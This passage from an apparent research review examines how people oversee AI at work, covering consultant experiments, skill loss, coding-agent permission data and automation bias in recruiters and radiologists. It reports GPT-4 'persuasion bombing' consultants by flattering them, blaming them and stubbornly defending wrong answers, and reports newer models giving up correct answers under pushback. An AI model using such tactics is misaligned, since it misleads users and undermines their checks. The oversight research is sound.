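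This makes sense if the aim is to get more done, since help is most valuable where a worker is weak. But it is nearly the opposite of what we would want for oversight. A technical writer can spot a clumsy sentence in her own field at a glance, but she may have no idea whether the AI's marketing plan is any good. She reviews work in her own specialty like Carla in the earlier example, who has the skill to find the error if she looks, but she reviews the marketing plan like Ben, who never learned that skill.

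Workers in the studies Law and Varanasi reviewed made both kinds of choice. Many delegated peripheral work that they could have done themselves, and they knew what a good result looked like. Software developers had AI write boilerplate code, and one had it write a short script to change the capitalization of file names. A designer who let AI render images said this freed up time to dabble in other areas.

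Others used AI to do work beyond their own abilities. At one startup without a specialist in interface text, designers often asked ChatGPT whether the text in their designs was appropriate. Amateur programmers had AI help them write code. People who use AI this way can produce work they aren't able to judge, unless they learn along the way. Some did learn, including developers who used AI to understand unfamiliar programming libraries. But one designer who used to spend a day or a week reading up for a project now collected the material and put it straight into GPT-4.

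Several of the writers Varanasi and colleagues surveyed had similarly decided not to keep struggling with skills they had only half acquired, since AI could fill the gap. A business writer reported spending less time learning new skills because AI could easily perform them. This is a problem for oversight because these writers stop learning before they can tell good work from bad.

Oviedo-Trespalacios, Laksanadjaja and Torkamaan (2026), in *Skill Development, Maintenance, Erosion, and Revaluation*, asked 38 professionals in the Netherlands how generative AI affected their skills. The group included consultants, engineers, lecturers and civil servants, and almost two-thirds were in the first five years of their careers. About 80% expected that generative AI could harm professional skills over time. Yet about 70% described situations in which their own skills had stayed much the same, and few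 thought they were currently too dependent on it.

Both views may be correct, since skills take time to fade and many of these people used AI sparingly. But people are also bad at noticing a gradual loss of skill. One participant used AI to draft a text in an unfamiliar style and later realized he had missed a chance to learn. He said his skills had not declined, but he had learned nothing new. A colleague who had the same experience and never thought about it again would report that nothing had changed.

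Some participants were content to lose certain skills, which one compared to letting their handwriting deteriorate. That is reasonable if the skill is useful only for producing the work, as handwriting is, but less so if the person still needs it to judge what the AI produces. Another participant said that workers no longer need to master a programming language, only to write the right prompts, and described the new role as a "controlling function". But someone who doesn't know the language can control the program only by running it and seeing what happens, which doesn't reveal every error.

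### What happens to checking

Workers who redesign their jobs often add checks as well as remove them. One freelance developer in the studies that Law and Varanasi reviewed did not trust AI, so they read and validated everything it wrote. Other people logged their changes to AI output. Fact-checkers in a Sudanese newsroom added a new check by using AI to challenge the assumptions in their own team's articles. Another developer switched off an AI coding assistant early in a project because its suggestions interrupted his thinking. This probably also let him form his own view before he saw the assistant's output.

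Some of the Dutch professionals were equally strict. One always assumed the AI was wrong and so checked every answer. Around 40% of the participants credited their stable skills to habits like this or to using AI rarely. But roughly half described using it automatically or without much thought. One of them wondered in the middle of a task why he was using it at all.

That participant also described an obvious error. ChatGPT had made a mistake in a model, the model didn't run, and he had to look elsewhere or work it out himself. Workers notice errors like this without being vigilant. Dealing with them keeps workers in practice and reminds them that the tool is fallible, but it can also mislead them about how errors usually appear. An analyst who has only seen errors that stop a model from running may come to assume that any model that runs is correct.

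In 2025, Lee and colleagues published a survey of 319 knowledge workers about their critical thinking when they used generative AI. According to Oviedo-Trespalacios and colleagues, workers with uncritical confidence in AI tended to report less critical thinking, which fits what theory predicts about trust and checking. But the workers reported both their own confidence and their own critical thinking, and someone who thought hard about a draft but missed its main error would still count as a critical thinker.

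Some workers use AI to check their work. A technical writer in the survey by Varanasi and colleagues said that tools now handled proofreading and fact-checking, which left more time for higher-value work. No human now checks the facts, but a questionnaire about job crafting could record the change as an improvement.

### Judgment kept at a bank

Workers sometimes craft their jobs to keep control of a decision. In 2016 a French bank began using a learning algorithm to tell its customer advisors whom to call. Each advisor received a list of customers, with products to offer and a suggested script. Managers at first expected the advisors to follow it. In interviews in 2018 and 2019, many employees said the system had reduced their autonomy and devalued what they knew about their customers.

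The advisors generally called the people on the list but often ignored the algorithm's advice about what to sell them. They asked customers questions and made their own recommendations, because the algorithm's proposals sometimes conflicted with what they knew about a customer's life. The managers relaxed their demands after about two years, having seen some of the algorithm's weaknesses themselves.

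This is the most hopeful case for oversight described here. The advisors had knowledge that the algorithm lacked, met the customers its advice affected, and could depart from that advice without asking anyone. Their job crafting strengthened all three advantages. They had a selfish motive, to remain useful, but it helped customers whenever the algorithm was wrong.

Nobody compared the advisors' recommendations with the algorithm's, so it is unclear whether the algorithm was wrong when they overruled it. An advisor who is proud of knowing her customers may overrule good advice as readily as bad. When she ignores the algorithm without recording why, she also withholds the feedback needed to improve it.

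### When coworkers bear the cost

Some advisors at the bank practiced avoidance crafting by shifting unwanted work onto colleagues who had less say over their jobs. They had trainees and temporary staff make the tedious calls to arrange customer appointments, and kept the interesting conversations for themselves.

Workers can also use AI to cut coworkers out of a process. At one game company, creative leaders who didn't want to wait for the artists used generative AI to make their own images for client pitches. Law and Varanasi warn that breaking work into pieces for AI in this way can erode established boundaries and safeguards. An artist drawing a scene for a pitch might also point out that the team could never build it in time, and leaders who generate the image themselves would miss that warning.

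The loss can be less obvious when a colleague still reviews the work. One of the Dutch professionals noticed that drafts now came back with only two comments, because AI had improved them before anyone else read them. The participant regretted learning less from this, and oversight may suffer too. Reviewers often treat rough writing as a sign of rough thinking, and AI removes that sign without necessarily improving the thinking. If a colleague therefore reads a polished draft more quickly, they are more likely to miss an error in the argument.

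A survey of a worker who redesigned her job around AI doesn't show how the change affected oversight. She may report higher productivity and better use of her time, and both reports may be true. To find out what happened to oversight, researchers would have to follow her work to the people who handle it next.

### AI use that managers don't know about

In the German survey, 41% of employees had adopted their AI system themselves. Their employers had not chosen the tool, and in many cases had probably not decided what it should be used for or who should check it. Willemsen and colleagues did not ask whether anyone else knew about the tool, so the figure does not show how many employees used it secretly.

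Willemsen and colleagues report that these employees were less satisfied, felt less productive and thought more about leaving than those whose employer had supplied the AI. But according to the coding described in the paper's methods, the same figures would mean the opposite, so the direction of this result is uncertain.

Willemsen and colleagues mention unauthorized use of AI, known as "shadow AI", as a governance and security problem. It is also an oversight problem, because people check work according to where they think it came from. A manager who knows an analyst well may look for her usual arithmetic slips and trust her account of the sources, since she always reads them. If an AI wrote the report, the arithmetic could be perfect and the account of the sources invented, but the manager would still check the arithmetic and trust the account.

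There is little direct evidence that workers conceal their use of AI. Some of the writers surveyed by Varanasi and colleagues said they were learning to "hide the evidence" of AI in their text. They may have meant only that they made it sound less mechanical to readers, which many clients would want. Either way, reviewers lose the signs that would prompt them to look more closely.

Workers may not mention using AI if their employer discourages it, or if there is no policy and so no particular reason to bring it up. Among writers who saw AI as a rival rather than a collaborator, 61% reported no explicit policy on its use, and 23% said their workplace discouraged it. Where employers encourage AI, workers can be open about using it but may still say little about how closely they check its output.

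Managers can have a false picture of how workers use an AI system even when they installed it and monitor its use. The French bank tracked how many customers on the algorithm's list its advisors met. Some advisors searched the new list for people who had visited in previous weeks and entered them as new appointments, so the managers' figures overstated how closely advisors followed the algorithm. These false entries may have preserved human judgment, but an analyst can also make a false record to hide a missing review, by ticking a box to confirm that he has checked an AI's draft.

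### What the studies measured

None of the studies reviewed here tested whether workers who had redesigned their jobs could catch an AI's errors. The table lists each study's outcomes and whatever came closest to such a test.

| Source | Outcomes | Closest to catching errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qiao | Job crafting and related behavior in 15 studies, such as learning, withholding knowledge and withdrawal | Nothing among the listed crafting outcomes |
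| Willemsen and colleagues | Job satisfaction, perceived productivity, engagement, thoughts of leaving, burnout | Employees' ratings of their own productivity |
| Bao and colleagues | Felt fit with AI, job performance | Supervisors' ratings of whether employees fulfilled their duties |
| Varanasi and colleagues | Job crafting, effort on skills, productivity, job satisfaction | Writers' reports of their effort on cognitive skills |
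| Law and Varanasi | Workers' accounts of changed tasks, roles and relationships | Accounts of verifying and correcting AI output |
| Oviedo-Trespalacios and colleagues | Perceived changes in skill | Accounts of validating AI answers |

The omission is partly a matter of tradition, since psychologists developed job crafting research to explain why some people thrive at work and so chose outcomes such as engagement and burnout. Law and Varanasi, by contrast, excluded experiments from their review because they wanted workers' own experience, and this also excluded most studies that could have counted errors.

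Measured performance can rise as oversight gets worse, so it is not a reliable substitute for measuring oversight itself. Suppose two analysts each approve 100 AI-written reports, ten of which contain a serious error. The first spends an hour on each report and corrects eight of the errors. The second spends ten minutes on each and corrects two. Until someone finds the missed errors, the second analyst looks six times as productive, and both could truthfully say that they review every report.

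### Why workers' own reports fall short

The example also shows why adding a question about errors to the next survey would not be enough. The first analyst noticed eight bad reports in a hundred and the second only two, so the second will rate the AI as more reliable. If asked how often errors get past her, she can only guess, because she cannot report errors she never noticed. Self-report works tolerably well for job satisfaction, which workers know best, but they are among the worst judges of their own catch rate, and the fewer errors they catch, the less they know about it.

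Surveys can also exaggerate the links between the things they measure. When the same person answers every question at one sitting, a good mood or a habit of agreeing can raise all the answers. In the German survey, the coefficient between approach crafting and engagement was 0.78, which is very high for two supposedly separate things. Willemsen and colleagues acknowledge that their figures may be inflated. They found a raw correlation of 0.46 between approach crafting and perceived productivity, while Bao and colleagues, who asked supervisors about performance, found 0.22 for crafting around AI. Inflated self-reports are one likely cause of the gap, though the two surveys also used different questions in different countries.

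One study in Qiao's review had supervisors rate how much their employees crafted their jobs. This avoids the problem of employees' moods affecting their answers, but supervisors often don't know about the changes employees make.

Most of these surveys were also cross-sectional. Researchers questioned people only once, so they cannot tell whether supportive AI encourages people to take on new challenges or whether people who like challenges get more out of AI and so find it supportive. Bao and colleagues spread their questions over four weeks, which helps a little, but they measured each thing only once. They could not tell whether an employee's performance improved after she redesigned her job or had been good all along. Four weeks is also far too short to detect skill fade, which may take years.

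Interviews reveal changes that survey designers would not have anticipated, such as the missing comments on a polished draft, and often explain why people made those changes. But interviewees choose what to tell, and few will volunteer that they approve work without reading it. In the review by Law and Varanasi, 15 of the 23 studies concerned people in technology or design, who may be unusually good at spotting software faults.

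The evidence is also aging. The German survey dates from June 2024, the studies in Law and Varanasi's review date from July 2024 or earlier, and the bank interviews predate generative AI. Most of the workers studied gave an AI one piece of a task and got one result back. Many people can now delegate a whole project to an agent, which gives them fewer chances to notice mistakes along the way.

To measure how many errors get through when workers redesign their jobs, researchers need to observe what people do with AI and know the right answers, as in the experiments with consultants.

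## Studies of people who chose their own way of using AI

In one such experiment, 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) had to recommend which of a fictional company's three brands should receive new investment. They all worked from the same interview notes and business data and wrote a memo to the chief executive. They could use GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, however they wished. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes how they used it across nearly 5,000 exchanges. The researchers had a correct answer in mind, so they could also see which ways of working led to it.

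### Cyborgs, centaurs and self-automators

The largest group, 60% of the consultants, worked through the whole task in conversation with GPT-4. Candelon and colleagues call them cyborgs. They broke the problem into parts, gave the AI a persona, added data and had it redo the analysis, pointed out contradictions, and asked it to check its results.

Another 14% were centaurs, who did the analysis themselves and used GPT-4 for specific tasks. They asked it for background on the industry, for a method, or for help with text they had already written. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one centaur who asked how to calculate a market's growth rate from 2013 to 2017, then used the formula it gave in Excel.

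The other 27% were self-automators (the shares add up to 101% because of rounding). They typically pasted all the data into a single prompt and had their answer after one or two exchanges. Of this group, 44% accepted GPT-4's output unchanged, and the rest made only superficial edits.

The styles differ in who decides what needs doing and who decides how to do it. Centaurs made both decisions themselves. Cyborgs decided what needed doing but let GPT-4 determine much of how to do it, and self-automators left both decisions to GPT-4. Nobody let the AI choose the tasks and then did them by hand.

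Centaurs recommended the correct brand most often. Their memos were about as persuasive as the cyborgs', and both groups wrote more persuasive memos than the self-automators. Candelon and colleagues rank the groups by accuracy but don't give percentages, so the size of the centaurs' lead is unclear. There were also only about 34 centaurs.

Self-automators unsurprisingly did worse than centaurs, but so did cyborgs, even though they questioned GPT-4 constantly and visibly checked its output far more than centaurs did. When cyborgs asked GPT-4 to check its work, they sometimes accepted a wrong answer because GPT-4 defended it confidently. Centaurs had less need to ask because they had worked through the data themselves and could compare GPT-4's suggestions with their own answers.

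A company could not easily tell these styles apart by looking at finished work. Candelon and colleagues point out that a cyborg who revises a memo with GPT-4 many times and accepts the last version can look the same in the data as a self-automator who accepts the first version.

Centaurs appeared to deepen their knowledge of the business problem, while cyborgs mainly learned how to work with AI. Self-automators appeared to do neither. The researchers based these claims largely on follow-up interviews, and a single task is weak evidence that anyone's expertise grew.

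Self-automation may be more common in ordinary work than in the study, where over a quarter of the consultants delegated nearly everything to AI. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *3 ways to use AI* that the consultants were unusually diligent and knew that researchers were studying them.

### Did the style make the difference?

The consultants picked their own styles, which makes the study relevant to job crafting but hard to interpret. Ability and diligence could explain both the style a consultant chose and the accuracy of the answer. A consultant who already knew how to compare brands had little reason to let GPT-4 do it, and would probably have found the right answer without AI. One who was unsure of the method, or didn't much care about the exercise, had good reason to paste in the data and accept the result.

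Candelon and colleagues advise companies to encourage the centaur style for decisions where accuracy matters most. That may be good advice, but their study can't show that a self-automator told to work like a centaur would become as accurate as one, since she might do the analysis herself and get it wrong.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) sorted people who used AI into automators, validators and cyborgs, with only nine people in each of the last two groups. The validators did worse than both the AI alone and people without AI. But style was again correlated with personal traits and abilities, such as curiosity, intellectual humility and skill at taking another person's perspective, so the study could not separate their effects. Separating them requires assigning styles to people, which a replication in preparation will do where feasible.

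### What happened when researchers assigned the AI at random

An earlier experiment at BCG avoided self-selection by randomly assigning 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. The study first appeared in 2023 and was published in *Organization Science* in March 2026. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, summarizes it.

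"Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier" introduced the term "jagged technological frontier" for the uneven boundary between what AI does well and what it does badly. Two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. The researchers gave consultants work from both sides.

On the product innovation tasks, which GPT-4 handled well, consultants who had it completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. The other assignment was a brand strategy case very similar to the one given to the 244 consultants. The spreadsheets pointed to one answer, but GPT-4 tended to miss clues in the interview notes that pointed to another. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% got the case right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who also had the introduction to prompting.

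Because GPT-4 was assigned at random, about 84 or 85 in every 100 consultants in the AI groups should also have been able to solve the case alone. So at least 14 in 100 of those with GPT-4, and about 24 in 100 of those who also had the introduction to prompting, missed an answer they would otherwise have found. Like Carla in the earlier example, they had the skill and didn't use it. The introduction did not protect them, and it may have made them more confident in GPT-4's answers.

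This experiment also affects how to interpret the centaurs' success. When GPT-4 tends to give the wrong answer, people who work almost as if they had no AI will do better than people who leave the analysis to it. On the innovation tasks, a self-automator might have done nearly as well as anyone, and in less time. Doing the analysis oneself takes extra time when the AI is right but can prevent mistakes when it is wrong. A worker who could always tell which case she was in would not need this precaution, but the consultants could not tell from GPT-4's polished answers which side of the frontier they were on.

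Later evidence suggests that some division of labor helps more generally. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, found that people with generative AI did better on average than people alone, but the combination still tended to do worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Results tended to be better in studies where the person and the AI did separate parts of the work. This association across studies is consistent with the centaurs' results but doesn't prove that their style of working caused them.

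### Questioning GPT-4 inside the chat

Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* reports on a study of the cyborgs' trouble with checking. The study covered 72 BCG consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's recommendations while working on the brand case. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in GPT-4's replies. According to the abstract of Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026), these results come from the study of 244 consultants.

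GPT-4's replies escalated as consultants questioned its recommendations. When a consultant asked for clarification or expressed doubt, it first added statistics and other information supporting its original recommendation. If the consultant pressed further, it apologized, flattered and promised transparency, but kept the recommendation. After still more questions, it used a wider mix of appeals to its own credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. In one reply, it apologized for the confusion and then blamed the consultant for not providing any financial data.

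The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". Downes, a writer on education technology, objects that a student who believed in an answer might defend it to a professor in much the same way. He also doubts that the brand case has a correct answer. If he is right about that, it would undermine the accuracy ranking too. But 84.5% of the consultants who worked on the similar case without AI reached the answer the researchers had in mind, which suggests that answer wasn't arbitrary.

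Downes's first objection has some merit, since a good analyst also defends a sound conclusion with more evidence. But the consultant can't judge whether the AI's defense is sound by how confident it is. Challenging the AI works as a check only if it responds differently when it is wrong.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI makes 100 recommendations and 30 are wrong. A consultant challenges each one with a probing question, and the AI withdraws 6 of the 30 wrong ones and 7 of the 70 right ones. If she discards the ones it withdraws, she removes 20% of the errors but also loses seven correct recommendations. Of the remaining recommendations, 72% are right, compared with 70% originally. She has learned almost nothing about which recommendations are right, though she probably feels much surer of the result.

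Questioning an AI is not an independent check because its reply comes from the same model and the same conversation as the original error. If GPT-4 had overlooked a remark in the interview notes, asking it to justify its choice was likely to produce more arguments based on the spreadsheet. A consultant could ask about the remark itself, which might well change the answer, but she would first have to read the notes and see that the remark mattered, and that would mean doing most of the checking herself.

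A worker can still use the conversation to check a claim if it leads her to outside evidence. She can ask which figures support the claim and then look them up, much as the centaur took a formula from GPT-4 and ran the numbers in Excel. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and suggest having separate AI "judges" criticize the output. A second model at least took no part in the conversation, but it may miss the same errors, and the automated judge for the Remote Labor Index was far too lenient.

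### How newer models respond to a challenge

GPT-4's behavior is out of date. AI companies have since worked on the opposite fault, sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) cites OpenAI's account of training GPT-5 to reduce sycophancy and Anthropic's account of training Opus 4.7 to resist pushback from users.

The results vary widely between models. *Certainty robustness* (2026) had models answer questions and then told them, "You are wrong!" Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 169 answers right before the challenge and 166 after it, because it changed 14 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 11 wrong ones. Another model fell from 131 right answers to 49, because it changed 93 right answers and corrected only 11 wrong ones. GPT-5.2 was less steady when the challenge only implied doubt than when it flatly contradicted the answer.

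Gemini 3 Pro was admirably stable, but users of either model would have been misled if they assumed that a changed answer meant a corrected error. Gemini switched between a right and a wrong answer 25 times, and 14 of those switches were from right to wrong. For the other model, it was 93 out of 104. GPT-4's persistence could leave a consultant with a wrong recommendation. A model that changes its answers this easily can also lead her to abandon a right one.

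GPT-5 did better in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026), which gave models made-up earlier answers and then disputed them. It was the only model with low scores for both sycophancy and, with one exception, stubbornness. But a capable model won't necessarily respond well to a challenge. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), models assessed correct engineering homework while a student insisted it was wrong. The models differed more in how well they resisted the student than in how well they solved the problems.

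Two studies from autumn 2026 disagree about whether challenging a model's answer without adding new content can get it to correct a mistake. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that such challenges made models abandon correct answers, and that neither challenging them nor asking again fixed wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that, in most settings tested, models with enough room to reason before replying corrected wrong answers more often than they abandoned correct ones. It suggests that some of the earlier bad results came from cutting the models' reasoning short. It tested small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions.

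So challenging a model that reasons at length may now be worth the few seconds it takes. But none of these tests involved professionals arguing with a model about a long piece of work, and even when a model often corrects itself, the user still has to find the errors it doesn't correct.

### Programmers learning a new library

People can check an AI's work outside the chat only if they know enough to do it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers who use AI while learning something new end up knowing it. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research in an Anthropic fellowship program.

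The 52 participants all had over a year of experience programming in Python, but none had used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two short coding tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that was capable of writing the complete solution. The other half had the instructions and a web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, in which they had to find bugs, read code and explain the ideas behind the library.

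The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The largest gap was on the debugging questions, the part of the quiz closest to catching an AI's errors. Shen and Tamkin had not planned that comparison in advance, but the result makes sense because the median participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to work out what had gone wrong each time, while the median participant with AI ran into only one.

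Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that access to AI reduced learning in that hour. It is not evidence about whether people lose skills they already have. The programmers with low scores were like Ben, who never learned to do the work he now reviews.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people in the AI group had used the assistant. They found six patterns, shown here with the average results for each.

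| How participants used the AI | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
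| Repeatedly had it fix or verify their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly above the 67% for the group without AI, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. Comparing the top 12 with the group without AI sets the better half of one group against the whole of the other, so it can't show that thoughtful use of AI does no harm to learning. If stronger or keener programmers tended to choose the thoughtful patterns, similar programmers without AI probably scored well above 67%, and even the thoughtful users may have learned less than they would have without AI.

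Someone in the bottom row who asks the AI to fix the same program for the tenth time may have learned little because they relied on it, or may have relied on it because they were lost from the start. Anthropic says in its own summary of the study that the analysis of patterns does not establish a causal link. The 86% in the top row is very weak evidence because it comes from only two people.

The patterns are still worth knowing about because some of them look so alike. The two people in the top row began as the full delegators did, by having the AI write their code, but they then asked questions about it. The people who most often used the AI to check or repair their work were the slowest and did worst on the quiz. Asking an AI to verify code therefore seems to be a poor way to learn, just as asking it to verify work was a poor check for the consultants.

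Four people began by asking the AI questions but had handed all the coding over to it by the second task. If the researchers had recorded only the first task, these people would have looked like careful users. An employee who redesigns her job around AI may change in the same way over several months without anyone observing it.

The setting was artificial. Participants received a flat fee, were told to work as fast as they could and would probably never need Trio again. An engineer who expected to maintain the code for years would have more reason to learn. On the other hand, the assistant worked through a chat window, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents that write and run code themselves to leave people with even less to learn from.

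In the first pilot study, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. Clearer instructions and warnings reduced this only to about 25%. The researchers eventually switched to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to make sure people complied. Employers who tell staff to do some of their work without AI may have a similar problem.

### How experienced users supervise coding agents

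Data from everyday use can show how people change their supervision of AI over hundreds of sessions. Claude Code is an Anthropic agent that edits files and runs commands for programmers. When Anthropic collected its first set of data, in late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code asked the user's permission before each action by default. Users could turn these requests off, and many did as they gained experience.

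In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent between messages from the user. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching for moments when they are needed.

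That would be better-targeted oversight, which is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence for it than it seems. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, so she has less need to interrupt. Once she turns the requests off, she can stop the agent midway only by interrupting, so interruptions would rise somewhat even if she were paying less attention than before. Only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

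The figures also come from comparing different people. Those who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, and may have been more trusting or more skilled from the start. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct.

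Whether dropping the approvals did any harm depends on how many dangerous requests users had been catching. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test how well people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

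The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they had less at stake than real users because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace these approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, if practiced users' true catch rate is near 5%, they lose very little oversight when they stop approving each action.

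They benefit only if they use the attention elsewhere, and there are signs that some do. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. That is a much more active kind of review, though many rejections may reflect a change of mind or taste. A plan is also short, and it concerns what the user wants, which she knows better than the agent does.

In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. The cyborgs divided the work with GPT-4 in roughly the same way, and they were less accurate than the centaurs, who also kept control of the method. Under this division, a user can carefully read and approve a sound plan to clean up old records, and the agent can still delete the wrong table.

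Expertise seems to make delegation safer. Experts apparently give the agent more freedom and are also better at rescuing the work. In the same data, each instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions by the agent, compared with about five for a novice. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions ended in verified success, compared with 4% of novices'. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, while other users abandoned 5 to 7%.

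However, part of this result comes from how expertise and success were measured. Claude itself rated each user's expertise from the transcript, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify and who tended to correct whom, so correcting the agent well would itself earn a user a high rating. "Trouble" meant visible trouble, such as a failed test or a frustrated user, and verified success meant signs such as passing tests, saved code or the user's own confirmation. A session in which the agent made a serious error that nobody noticed would probably count as a success.

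Together, the data suggest that experienced users direct their oversight better when they stop approving single actions, because those approvals caught so little. The data don't show that the total amount of oversight has stayed as high. Some users have removed it, with 25% of interactive sessions now starting in a mode that bypasses all permission requests.

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started with the automated check instead of manual approval, unless the user or an administrator has set something else, so users no longer have to choose it. Experienced users who stopped approving each command had first read a few hundred of them, and may have learned what the agent does and where it goes wrong. New users can now skip that stage. They may be safer today as a result, since the testers rarely caught dangerous commands, but nobody has measured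 what these users will be able to catch after 750 sessions.

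## Experiments on whether people catch AI errors

Experimenters can avoid self-selection by deciding who gets which AI and where it makes errors. Participants then can't redesign the job, which makes the setting less like real work, but the researchers know where the errors are and can count the ones participants catch.

### Recruiters with a better or a worse AI

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job. They had to choose whom to interview based only on whether the candidate had enough mathematical ability. The applications came from data on people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew how good each candidate was at math. Recruiters earned their normal hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

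The experiment randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI, with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, with one that was right about 85% of the time, or with perfect predictions. The instructions stated the AI's accuracy, and recruiters got feedback on their first 12 decisions. The table covers the other 32 decisions and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures are approximate because they include statistical adjustments.

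| AI assistance | Followed the AI | Decided correctly | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| Right 75% of the time | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| Right 85% of the time | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Always right | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about a third less time on each application than those with the 75% AI. But they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the weaker AI may have made people work harder, rather than the stronger AI making them work less. The difference in correct decisions between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance. Dell'Acqua's conclusion that the weaker AI led to better judgments rests on a second measure that also took recruiters' confidence into account, and the difference on that measure was borderline significant (p = 0.05 to 0.06).

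Dell'Acqua uses a mathematical model to explain why a better AI might do harm. A person sees the AI's signal, works out how likely the candidate is to be good, and does a full check only if she is still unsure. If a check costs a tenth of what a correct decision is worth, she checks whenever she is less than 90% sure either way. A more precise AI leaves her unsure less often, so she checks fewer candidates. She makes mistakes only when the AI is somewhere between useless and perfect, because she checks everyone if it is useless and doesn't need to check anyone if it is perfect. The model assumes that a full check always gives the right answer, whereas recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time.

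The averages in the table also imply rough catch rates. Recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI overruled about half of its errors, but also more than a fifth of its correct recommendations. Those with the 75%-accurate AI overruled nearly all of its errors and almost a third of its correct recommendations. The second catch rate looks too high for people of this ability, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Still, recruiters clearly overruled the weaker AI more often, including when it was right.

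Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, would remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one, because the better AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, while recruiters using it were right 74% of the time. He also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The instructions described the two AIs with different words as well as different percentages (one had made "a few mistakes", the other "some mistakes"), and nobody can tell which difference mattered. He is more optimistic about the result on time and effort.

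### Radiologists shown the wrong category

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for findings in breast images. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

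| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows the catch rate, because anyone who chose the right category after a wrong suggestion must have rejected that suggestion. Even the very experienced radiologists caught fewer than half of the errors. They averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

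The gap between the columns somewhat exaggerates the harm because it compares wrong advice with right advice, which probably accounts for some of the radiologists' success in the first column. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that no patient depended on the answers. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but it doesn't show how often this would happen in a hospital.

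Sánchez cites an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either AI or a human expert. The advice hurt their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels.

### Physicians trained to question AI

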